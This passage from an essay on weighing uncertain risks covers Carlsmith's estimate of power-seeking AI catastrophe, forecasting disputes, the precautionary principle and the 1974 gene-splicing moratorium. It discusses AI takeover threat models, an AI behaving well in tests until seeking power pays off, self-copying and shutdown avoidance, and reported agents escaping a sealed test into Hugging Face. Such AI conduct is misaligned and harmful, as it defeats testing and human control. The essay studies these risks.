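| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Inferred from faults in training |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Conjectured at this scale |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | Conjectured |
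| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 40% | Mostly a value judgement |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Raising the first five by ten points each gives 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten points gives just under 2 per cent. His own low and high guesses for each step give results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He said that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly.

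Comparing his estimates with the superforecasters' step by step is more informative than either total. They thought the first three steps were more likely than he did, and put the chance of reaching the fourth step twice as high. But they gave the last three steps a combined probability of 0.5 per cent, while he gave them 25 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens after somebody has built a dangerous system. Fast progress in AI should raise both estimates, but it does little to close the gap between them.

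Carlsmith also explained what could make each step false. Collections of specialised programs might do the useful work without any system that plans. Ordinary testing might expose most dangerous tendencies before release. Early accidents might frighten governments into acting. Damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is also still far from the defeat of humanity.

The assessment of each step has to change as evidence arrives. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes. People disagree about whether the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is such an example.

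Carlsmith has become more worried. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. The later figure has no end date, so it is not directly comparable with his estimate of the risk by 2070.

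### Vivid chains and too many stages

A detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. But an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion.

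Warnings about technology are prone to this mistake because they have to describe a future nobody has seen. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Carlsmith recognised this problem in his own scenario, which he described as a very specific way for things to go, and he thought such scenarios are generally wrong.

Splitting an argument into steps can also make a likely event look improbable. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction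 markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such results. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had come true. They tend to give middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total. They also overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

The first error can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 20 per cent chance of being far more popular than pundits think. If he is, he has a 95 per cent chance of passing each stage, and if not, 39 per cent. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any single stage is about 50 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent. But his real chance of passing all six is 15 per cent, because his unknown popularity affects every stage. Once he has passed four, he is probably far more popular than pundits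 think, and his chance of passing the last two is 83 per cent.

Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the whole method doomed. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and Carlsmith points out that stating an argument in one or two steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote his six steps as three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This was a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to his own answer.

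The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that Carlsmith's framing biases people towards low estimates because it treats catastrophe as needing many steps. Safety may need many steps too. Suppose that humanity is safe only if researchers find a reliable method of control, every leading developer adopts it, and nobody later abandons it. Choosing middling probabilities for these steps then produces a high estimate of disaster. If each has a 70 per cent chance, safety is 34 per cent likely and disaster is 66 per cent likely.

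*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error, in which a writer lists many routes to disaster and adds up their probabilities. If ten routes are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leading to disaster is 65 per cent. If all ten depend on the same rare condition, the total could be close to 10 per cent. Writers can catch many of these mistakes by stating both the route to harm and the route to safety, then checking that the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

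### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

When a critic says there is no evidence for one of the steps, Bayes' rule shows how much that should lower confidence in the warning. Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a harm if the harm is real, and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If it finds nothing, the probability that the warning is right falls from Mazur's 58 per cent to about 23 per cent. If the study had just a 10 per cent chance of detecting the harm, the same result would lower the probability only to about 57 per cent.

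A trial that finds no cases of a harm can still set an upper limit on the risk. If the harm affects each person with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if no cases appear among *n* people, the rate is below about 3 in *n* with 95 per cent confidence.

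| People in the trial, none harmed | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The 1976 swine flu vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated. At that rate, a trial of 3,000 volunteers would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing no extra cases.

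The rule also assumes that any case would be noticed and attributed to the right cause. Many feared harms are extra cases of a common illness. If a product raises the share of people who get a disease from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, researchers need about 163,000 people in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even a large study can be too short. Following a million asbestos workers for ten years would have revealed little about their risk of mesothelioma, because the disease appears so long after exposure.

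For software, each test run can serve as a trial. Ten thousand runs without a dangerous action would put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which still allows 300 failures a day at a million daily uses. The bound holds only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term aims might behave well until seeking power was worth the risk of detection, in which case clean runs would put no bound on the failure rate in use.

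### What would change each side's mind

If bad behaviour by an AI system would raise a person's estimate of the risk, good behaviour must lower it, even though the system may be hiding misbehaviour. This follows from a rule of probability that today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the person would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is.

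A worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks a particular warning sign is 60 per cent likely to appear by 2030. If seeing the sign would raise their estimate to 24 per cent, not seeing it by then must lower the estimate to 14 per cent. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and thinks the sign is 10 per cent likely to appear. If seeing it would raise their estimate to 5 per cent, not seeing it by 2030 must lower the estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

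Carlsmith's own list of doubts includes observations that should lower a warner's estimate of the danger, such as tests that reliably catch power-seeking or governments that respond firmly to small accidents. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he also asks people who call the danger silly what it would take to change their minds.

In *Apocalyptomania*, written after a 2017 speech by Elon Musk, the philosopher Don Howard argued that nobody was trying to build a universal AI because the market wanted systems for particular tasks, and he expected that to continue. Companies now sell general-purpose models to millions of customers, so one of his reasons for calm no longer holds, and his estimate of the risk should have risen.

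The Forecasting Research Institute organised a search for such observations in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the search brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Each participant gave conditional forecasts, which are estimates of the danger given each possible answer.

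One of the strongest questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of 20. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

The two sides' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, meaning extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result, which suggests that many sceptics accept most of the steps from AI to severe harm but doubt that they would happen quickly or end in extinction.

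*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, also traced the dispute to particular steps. It sorted arguments made on a popular podcast into definitions, facts, causes and values, and found that disagreement over extinction came mainly from beliefs about causes. One camp thinks engineers can design safety into a complex system, and the other expects such a system to behave in ways nobody designed. Few observations before 2030 could settle that question, which may explain why the institute's participants found so little to change their minds.

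### The dispute over quoting a probability of doom

People in the AI debate often reduce all of this to one figure, "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable. Two writers object to this practice in a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems. They say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent their careers separating environmental scares from real risks. They want critics to examine the actual pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that only seem precise.

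They also object to the focus on extinction. By their account, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. The study found extinction through deliberate heating of the climate plausible. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. A single probability of extinction would count even a nuclear war that killed billions as survivable, and it wouldn't cover people using AI to make weapons, which they consider the more obvious danger.

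Other critics doubt that a probability of extinction by AI means anything. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a tested theory. Estimates of extinction by AI have neither, so they rest on personal judgement. Howard calls probabilities for one-of-a-kind events "blind guessing". In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the writer multiplied the probabilities of 11 claims and got about 37.5 per cent, thought it too high, and discounted it to 3.38 per cent. A year later his estimate was 17.42 per cent, and the two decimal places overstate its precision.

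The best reply is that a number can be the conclusion of an argument about pathways instead of a substitute for one. Carlsmith published figures because "significant risk" can mean almost anything, and because figures let people see where they disagree. If he and the superforecasters had both written "serious but uncertain", readers could not have seen the gap between them over his last three steps. There can also be evidence for the parts of a disaster when there is no record of the whole. The shuttle engineers likewise based their estimate on knowledge of the components, not on a long record of lost shuttles.

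People who refuse to put a number on a risk still judge how likely it is. The Breakthrough essay calls some scenarios farcical and others plausible, but a reader cannot tell whether "farcical" means one in 100 or one in a billion. The essay's objection to numerical estimates is strong when a figure comes with no account of how the harm would happen. It is much weaker against Carlsmith's report, which sets out its assumptions and arithmetic so that critics can challenge them.

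Two people can also give the same probability for different reasons. One may say 10 per cent after studying strong evidence on both sides, and another because there is hardly any evidence. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends rating the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome separately. Suppose an expert assigns 10 per cent of their confidence to the evidence for a disaster and 30 per cent to the evidence against, and leaves 60 per cent uncommitted. The brief's method would give a range from 10 to 70 per cent, and most of that width would come from ignorance that research might reduce.

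How precise a risk estimate has to be depends on the decision. A doctoral researcher in risk analysis, writing in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, advises working out the decision threshold before estimating anything. If a government would require outside safety tests at a risk of one in 1,000, it would require them whether the true risk is 1 or 20 per cent. If it is considering a halt to development, the difference could matter a great deal.

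## Weighing unlikely harms that are severe or permanent

A decision threshold is the lowest probability of harm at which a protective measure is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, *L* the size of the loss, *e* the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The measure is therefore worth taking when

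*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

A safety rule is worth adopting when the probability of harm exceeds *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*), where *C* is the rule's cost, *e* is the share of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the loss the harm would cause. Suppose a rule costs 1, the harm would cause a loss of 200, and the rule would prevent half of it. The threshold is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 1 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should both support the rule.

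Doubts about whether a measure would work matter as much as doubts about the danger. If the same rule would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. So someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous might still oppose a slowdown in one country because they expect its rivals to keep developing it.

In the forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Both estimates are high enough to justify a measure with a threshold of 0.1 per cent, but too low to justify one with a threshold of 10 per cent.

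When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, knowing the range of possible outcomes is sometimes enough to make a decision. *'We simply do not know'*, an essay on regulation under uncertainty, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and would bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which makes it worthwhile anywhere in that range. The method fails if both the costs and the benefits could be anything from zero to an amount as large as the loss of civilisation.

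### Why permanence matters

Suppose a new technology has an 8 per cent chance of being harmful. It would bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. A perfect test would cost 1, and the developer would cancel the release if the test found harm. The table compares this case with one in which people can reverse the harm at a total cost of 10.

| | Permanent harm, costing 100 | Reversible harm, costing 10 |
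|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 8.4 |
| Test first | 0.92 × 10 − 1 = 8.2 | 0.92 × 10 − 1 = 8.2 |

If the harm is permanent, releasing the technology now is better than never releasing it, but testing it first is better still, by 7. If the harm is reversible, releasing the technology, watching for trouble and repairing any damage is slightly better.

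Economists call the advantage of waiting for information an option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness whose future value is unknown. The owner can preserve it now and develop it later, but cannot undo development. Preservation therefore has extra value if the owner may learn more in the meantime, even if the owner is not particularly averse to risk. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for option value.

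Testing first would still be worth 6.2 even if the test caught only three in four harmful technologies, provided it never flagged a safe one as harmful. It would remain worthwhile as long as the test caught at least one in eight. But a pause in which nobody learns anything has no option value. This is a problem for proposals to pause AI development, because the specialists and sceptics who worked together in 2023 found few observations before 2030 that would change their minds. To be worthwhile, a pause would have to produce evidence they had not thought of, or give people time to build protections.

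Delay can also do harm. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of what people learn while they wait from the net value of waiting. In the example, the information is worth 8. If waiting also postponed benefits worth 2, the advantage of testing would fall from 7 to 5, and if it postponed benefits worth 7, the advantage would disappear. Some of these losses are permanent, since a child who goes blind for lack of vitamin A doesn't recover when regulators later approve golden rice.

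### The weak and strong precautionary principle

The precautionary principle applies similar reasoning to law. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. The European Union's treaties now include it, and France added it to its constitution in 2005. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), an economics paper, reports more than 20 definitions and ranks the main ones by strictness.

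| Version | What it requires | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: Rio Declaration, 1992 | If the damage could be serious or permanent, governments may not use the lack of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse to delay precautions that are cost-effective | Not stated |
| Strong: Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Precautions against any threat to health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" | The proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof |
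| Strictest: Brent Blackwelder, 2002 | A halt to the activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur" | The proponent must prove complete safety |

Governments agreed on the Rio text at a United Nations conference. The Wingspread text came from 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists who met in Wisconsin. Blackwelder was an environmental campaigner.

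Under the Rio version, unsettled science is not an excuse for doing nothing. This version is compatible with the threshold formula because it limits precautions to cost-effective ones, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. The Wingspread version mentions neither cost nor the seriousness of the harm. No study can satisfy the strictest version, because even a very large trial with no injuries leaves some risk plausible, and an opponent could always ask for a larger one. Kaivanto notes that even criminal courts, which require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, accept slightly less than certainty.

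Some advocates of new technology take the opposite extreme. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has urged governments to replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", under which speculative concerns about AI should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto argues that the strictest versions of both principles give one side absolute priority over the other, which makes compromise impossible. The weak versions are compatible because, under both, decision-makers consider the harm of wrongly stopping a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it.

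### Sunstein's objection that every choice is risky

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because there are risks on every side.

The first is lost benefits. Long trials before a government approves a drug protect patients from unsafe medicines, but other patients die while a good drug is still in testing. Many people likewise believe that a ban on genetically modified food would cause deaths in poor countries by keeping out cheaper or healthier crops. Sunstein argues that a principle that acts on possible deaths must count these too, though he doesn't claim that the critics of a ban are right.

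Protective measures can also create new dangers. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Substitutes for asbestos carry risks of their own. A stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water could make some people less safe, because higher water bills might lead them to use private wells that contain more arsenic.

The third reason is that expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one additional death range from $7 million to $50 million, and researchers dispute them all. The arsenic limit that the Clinton administration proposed would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between six and a little over 100 lives. On those estimates, its cost would have led to between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Because people could die under either the old limit or the new one, the strong principle, read literally,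 forbids both.

The threshold formula can include these costs. Let *B* be the lost benefits, *q* the chance that the measure causes a new harm, and *M* the size of that harm. The measure is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *B* + *q* × *M*

Suppose the earlier rule, with a cost of 1 and a threshold of 1 per cent, addresses a danger that is 2 per cent likely. The rule prevents an expected loss of 2, twice its cost. But if it also prevents benefits worth 0.5 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a new harm of 80, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.8, or 2.3, and the rule does more harm than good. People who propose a measure usually know its cost, *C*, but often ignore the lost benefits and new risks.

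Sunstein's argument is decisive against the literal wording of the strong precautionary principle, but it isn't an argument against any particular precaution. For example, fitting a smoke alarm and going without one both carry risks, but the risks of fitting one are far smaller.

### Gardiner and Steel's replies

Some defenders have tried to rescue the precautionary principle by ignoring risks below a minimum level of evidence. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, explains that this doesn't work because the harmful side effects of a precaution may also meet the minimum. The principle would then recommend both taking and not taking the same precaution.

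In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricted the precautionary principle to a small set of cases. He adapted the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a gunshot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it seems sensible to choose B. Gardiner would follow this rule only if people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about what they would give up, and would otherwise face a credible threat of disaster.

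The essay on uncertainty argues that this is close to trivial, because nobody disputes that people should avoid a possible catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing. People usually disagree about expensive measures. Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions because the cost of cutting emissions was manageable, but the essay argues that rapid cuts could raise energy prices and cause unemployment and poverty. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.

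Gardiner's conditions sometimes hold in practice. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. A company gives up little by changing the gas in a spray can. His rule is useful against people who demand proof before accepting even a cheap measure, but it does not cover expensive ones.

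Steel's answer covers more cases. He agrees with Sunstein that precautions can be harmful, and he argues that a proportionate precaution must be both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheapest of the measures that pass this test.

For example, suppose a government bans nuclear power under the rule "restrict any activity if there is some evidence that it could kill many people." If utilities would replace the reactors with coal plants, whose smoke also kills people, the same rule would restrict the ban, so the rule cannot justify it. The rule could justify stricter inspections that keep the reactors open. If it could justify either of two inspection schemes, the government should choose the cheaper one. Steel uses the same reasoning to answer the objection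 that the precautionary principle could justify almost anything, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preventive war, the principle cannot justify one.

Steel's answer removes the contradiction Sunstein found, but people still have to decide which side effects are plausible enough to count. Someone determined to ban or sell a technology can dismiss the harms of doing so as speculative.

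### Taleb's argument from ruin

Other defenders of precaution think weighing costs against benefits is the wrong method for the worst dangers. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argue that some losses, which they call ruin, are different in kind. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing, and an extinct species can't recover.

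Taleb and colleagues argue first that small risks of ruin add up. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin may seem reasonable each time, but the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 such actions and 95 per cent after 30,000. Second, they measure harm by how long the damage lasts as well as by how bad it is, so destruction that lasts forever counts as an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is greater than any finite benefit.

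Taleb and colleagues reserve their rule for harm that can spread through a connected system until it affects all of it. The rule does not cover crossing the street, because one road death does not cause others. They would also leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident is local.

Taleb and colleagues class genetically modified (GM) organisms as a ruin problem. Pollen from a modified crop can fertilise wild relatives, and nobody can then remove the new genes. By 2014 almost 90 per cent of American corn and 94 per cent of soybeans were genetically modified, so an undetected fault could affect a large part of the food supply. In traditional breeding, they argue, farmers change plants gradually and in many places, so a harmful variety dies out locally. They do not accept the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety, because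 in a ruin problem evidence of harm would come too late. They compare the argument that GM crops could prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

#### What the critics answered

Plant scientists replied that ordinary crops would fail the same test. The Parrott Lab, a plant-breeding group at the University of Georgia, described the feared disaster as one variety spreading around the world and then dying of a new disease. The group pointed out that a conventionally bred plant could in theory do the same, but the odds are almost zero in both cases. No plant species grows everywhere, and adapting a crop to a region's temperature, soil and day length takes many genes.

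Trevor Charles, a biologist, objected that farmers plant huge areas with a single crop whether or not it is genetically modified. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and colleagues answered that they had listed modification and single-crop farming as separate causes of risk, and that each makes the other worse. They also cited a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which ranked 12 ways of changing a plant by how likely each was to cause unintended effects. Three of the four most likely were forms of genetic engineering.

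But the ranking does not separate engineering from breeding. Mutation breeding, in which breeders expose plants to chemicals or radiation and keep the useful mutants, ranked highest. One form of gene transfer between closely related species ranked below ordinary cross-pollination between them. Taleb and colleagues replied that the ranking covered genetic effects, not effects on whole organisms or ecosystems, and conceded that heavy use of mutation breeding would also be a concern. A rule based on the ranking would restrict some conventional varieties and permit some engineered ones.

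Taleb and colleagues are right that a gene released into wild plants may stay there permanently, but a permanent change need not be a catastrophe. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post from the NESS, a group of American sceptics, makes this point about invasive species, which can devastate an ecosystem but usually lead to a new balance instead of total collapse. According to the post, feeding seven billion people without GM crops also means relying more on other methods that have their own risks.

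If ruin counts as an infinite loss, and a ban on GM crops has even a tiny chance of leading to famine, war and the end of civilisation, then the expected loss is infinite with or without the ban, and comparing the two can't show which is better. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks, such as natural variation, as "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived billions of years of it. But this means that they too ignore probabilities below some level, and the dispute is again about which risks are that small.

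The first part of their argument, that the chance of ruin approaches certainty, also assumes that each action is as risky as the last. If people learned from experience and each action were half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 1 in 5,000. So the argument is strongest for actions that people repeat without learning, and for harms with a known way of spreading worldwide, such as a contagious disease.

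### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Even a finite loss can dominate an expected-loss calculation if it is large enough. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of eight lives. If the loss includes, say, 10 quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss is 10 million lives, and preventing that risk would be worth as much as saving 10 million people for certain. The result depends on whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and nobody can tell those apart.

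Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the reversal test, illustrated the problem with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a large reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps increasing the promised reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes it seem worth handing over the wallet. The same trick works with threats, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could demand any precaution.

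One proposed limit is to ignore probabilities below a fixed floor, such as one in a million. This rule is simple, but the floor is arbitrary, and people can get under it by dividing a risk into parts. If 10,000 separate projects each have a one in two million chance of causing the same disaster, every project is below the floor, but their combined risk is about 0.5 per cent.

Another limit is to require a credible way for the harm to happen. Gardiner asks for realistic threats, and Steel favours applying the principle when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism for a catastrophe. This requirement would exclude the mugger, but it would also miss dangers that nobody yet understands. Companies had been selling CFCs for about four decades before chemists explained in 1974 how the gases could destroy ozone.

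A third approach is to cap how much any loss can count, or to give worst cases extra weight without letting them decide everything, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes. Either would defeat the mugger's argument, but someone has to choose the cap or the weight, and that choice depends partly on how much people today owe future generations.

Another useful check is whether the measure would reduce the danger at all. When the only evidence for a disaster is that somebody can imagine it, people can usually imagine the measure causing a disaster too. If there is no reason to think one more likely than the other, they roughly cancel out, so *e* in the formula is about zero and a huge *L* makes no difference.

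These limits concern tiny probabilities, and many estimates of AI risk are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is about one in 260. A critic who thinks these figures are far too high should dispute the evidence for them, which comparing believers to the mugger's victim does not do.

Low estimates may also be less reassuring than they seem, because the analysis behind them could be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a danger at 0.1 per cent, but there is a one in ten chance that the analysis is flawed and the true risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.59 per cent, almost six times the original estimate. Taleb and colleagues argue similarly that people who distrust climate models should want more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

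### Marks of a fitting response

Once a danger passes the threshold, people still have to decide how much to do about it. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes precaution as a matter of degree, with trade-offs at every level. Suppose a harm that would cost 200 has a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. A government can choose from three measures. The figures are invented, and the cost column includes lost benefits.

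| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 0.2 | 10% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Compulsory testing | 1 | 60% | 6 | 5 |
| Ban | 8 | 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 |

All three are better than doing nothing, so a campaigner could truthfully say that the ban is worth its cost. But the ban costs 7 more than testing and prevents only 3.5 more of the expected loss, so it is the better choice only when the danger is more than 10 per cent likely. The label is cheaper than testing but leaves most of the danger in place. A fitting response is therefore the cheapest one that deals adequately with the danger.

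A proportionate response should also have an end date or a condition for ending it, because the option value of waiting comes from learning something that could change the decision. Regulators should say in advance what results would lead them to lift or tighten the restriction. Otherwise, opponents of a technology can keep asking for one more study, and its makers can call any restriction permanent.

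An end date works for precautions against harms that would appear quickly. For slow harms, a condition based on evidence is safer, since a five-year restriction on asbestos would have expired decades before the first cases of mesothelioma. Sometimes the condition should trigger the measure instead of ending it. In 1976, the US government could have manufactured the swine flu vaccine and stored it until the virus began to spread. This would have saved little on production but spared healthy people the side effects.

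Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test a product for a limited time with a limited number of users, put both ideas into practice. Kaivanto recommends them when the likely losses from a false alarm and a missed warning are close enough that the best policy is to wait and monitor. The small scale limits the harm while regulators learn which error would be worse. This works only if the product stays inside the sandbox. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to be sealed, so a sandbox for advanced AI needs proof that it can contain the system before it can count as a low-risk precaution.

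The third mark is funding for the missing evidence. A government that restricts a technology because the science is uncertain, but doesn't fund the research, can't know when to lift the restriction. This failing seems common, since the European Union and the US Department of Agriculture spent only tiny shares of their research budgets on studying hazards. The history of leaded petrol shows why the money should go to researchers who do not depend on the manufacturer.

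Companies can pay part of the cost. The European Environment Agency recommends assurance bonds, in which a company deposits money before starting a risky activity and loses some or all of it if the activity causes damage. This gives the company a reason to look for problems early.

Some useful evidence is also cheap to collect. The agency describes three chemicals that regulators restricted quickly after doctors or the victims themselves noticed a pattern: the drug diethylstilboestrol, vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. In each case, the pattern involved only four to seven people with a very rare cancer or a reduced sperm count. An inexpensive register of rare diseases can therefore reveal some harms, although it would not detect a small rise in a common illness.

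## Gene splicing and genetically modified crops

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of the most promising experiments in their field, although none had hurt anyone. Biologists had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Decades have passed since the alarm over this technique and the later one over genetically modified (GM) crops, so both can now be checked against what happened.

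### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object. By 1973 other groups had moved toad DNA into *E. coli*, where it replicated. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and Berg chaired its committee.

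In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been better evaluated or someone had found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to pay for experiments on the danger, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

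The feared route to harm had four main steps, and the evidence for them was uneven.

| Step | Evidence in 1974 |
|---|---|
| Spliced DNA copies itself inside *E. coli* | Observed |
| *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease | Observed |
| The laboratory strain escapes, survives in people and spreads | Conjectured |
| The new gene causes cancer, poisoning or an untreatable infection | Conjectured |

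Berg's committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

There was already some reason to think the danger was small. *The DNA Dilemma*, in Invention & Technology, points out that biologists had worked with *E. coli* for decades without needing special precautions. But people did catch infections through laboratory work. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike published an analysis of 3,921 such infections, mostly from microbes already known to be dangerous.

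### Asilomar and the four levels of containment

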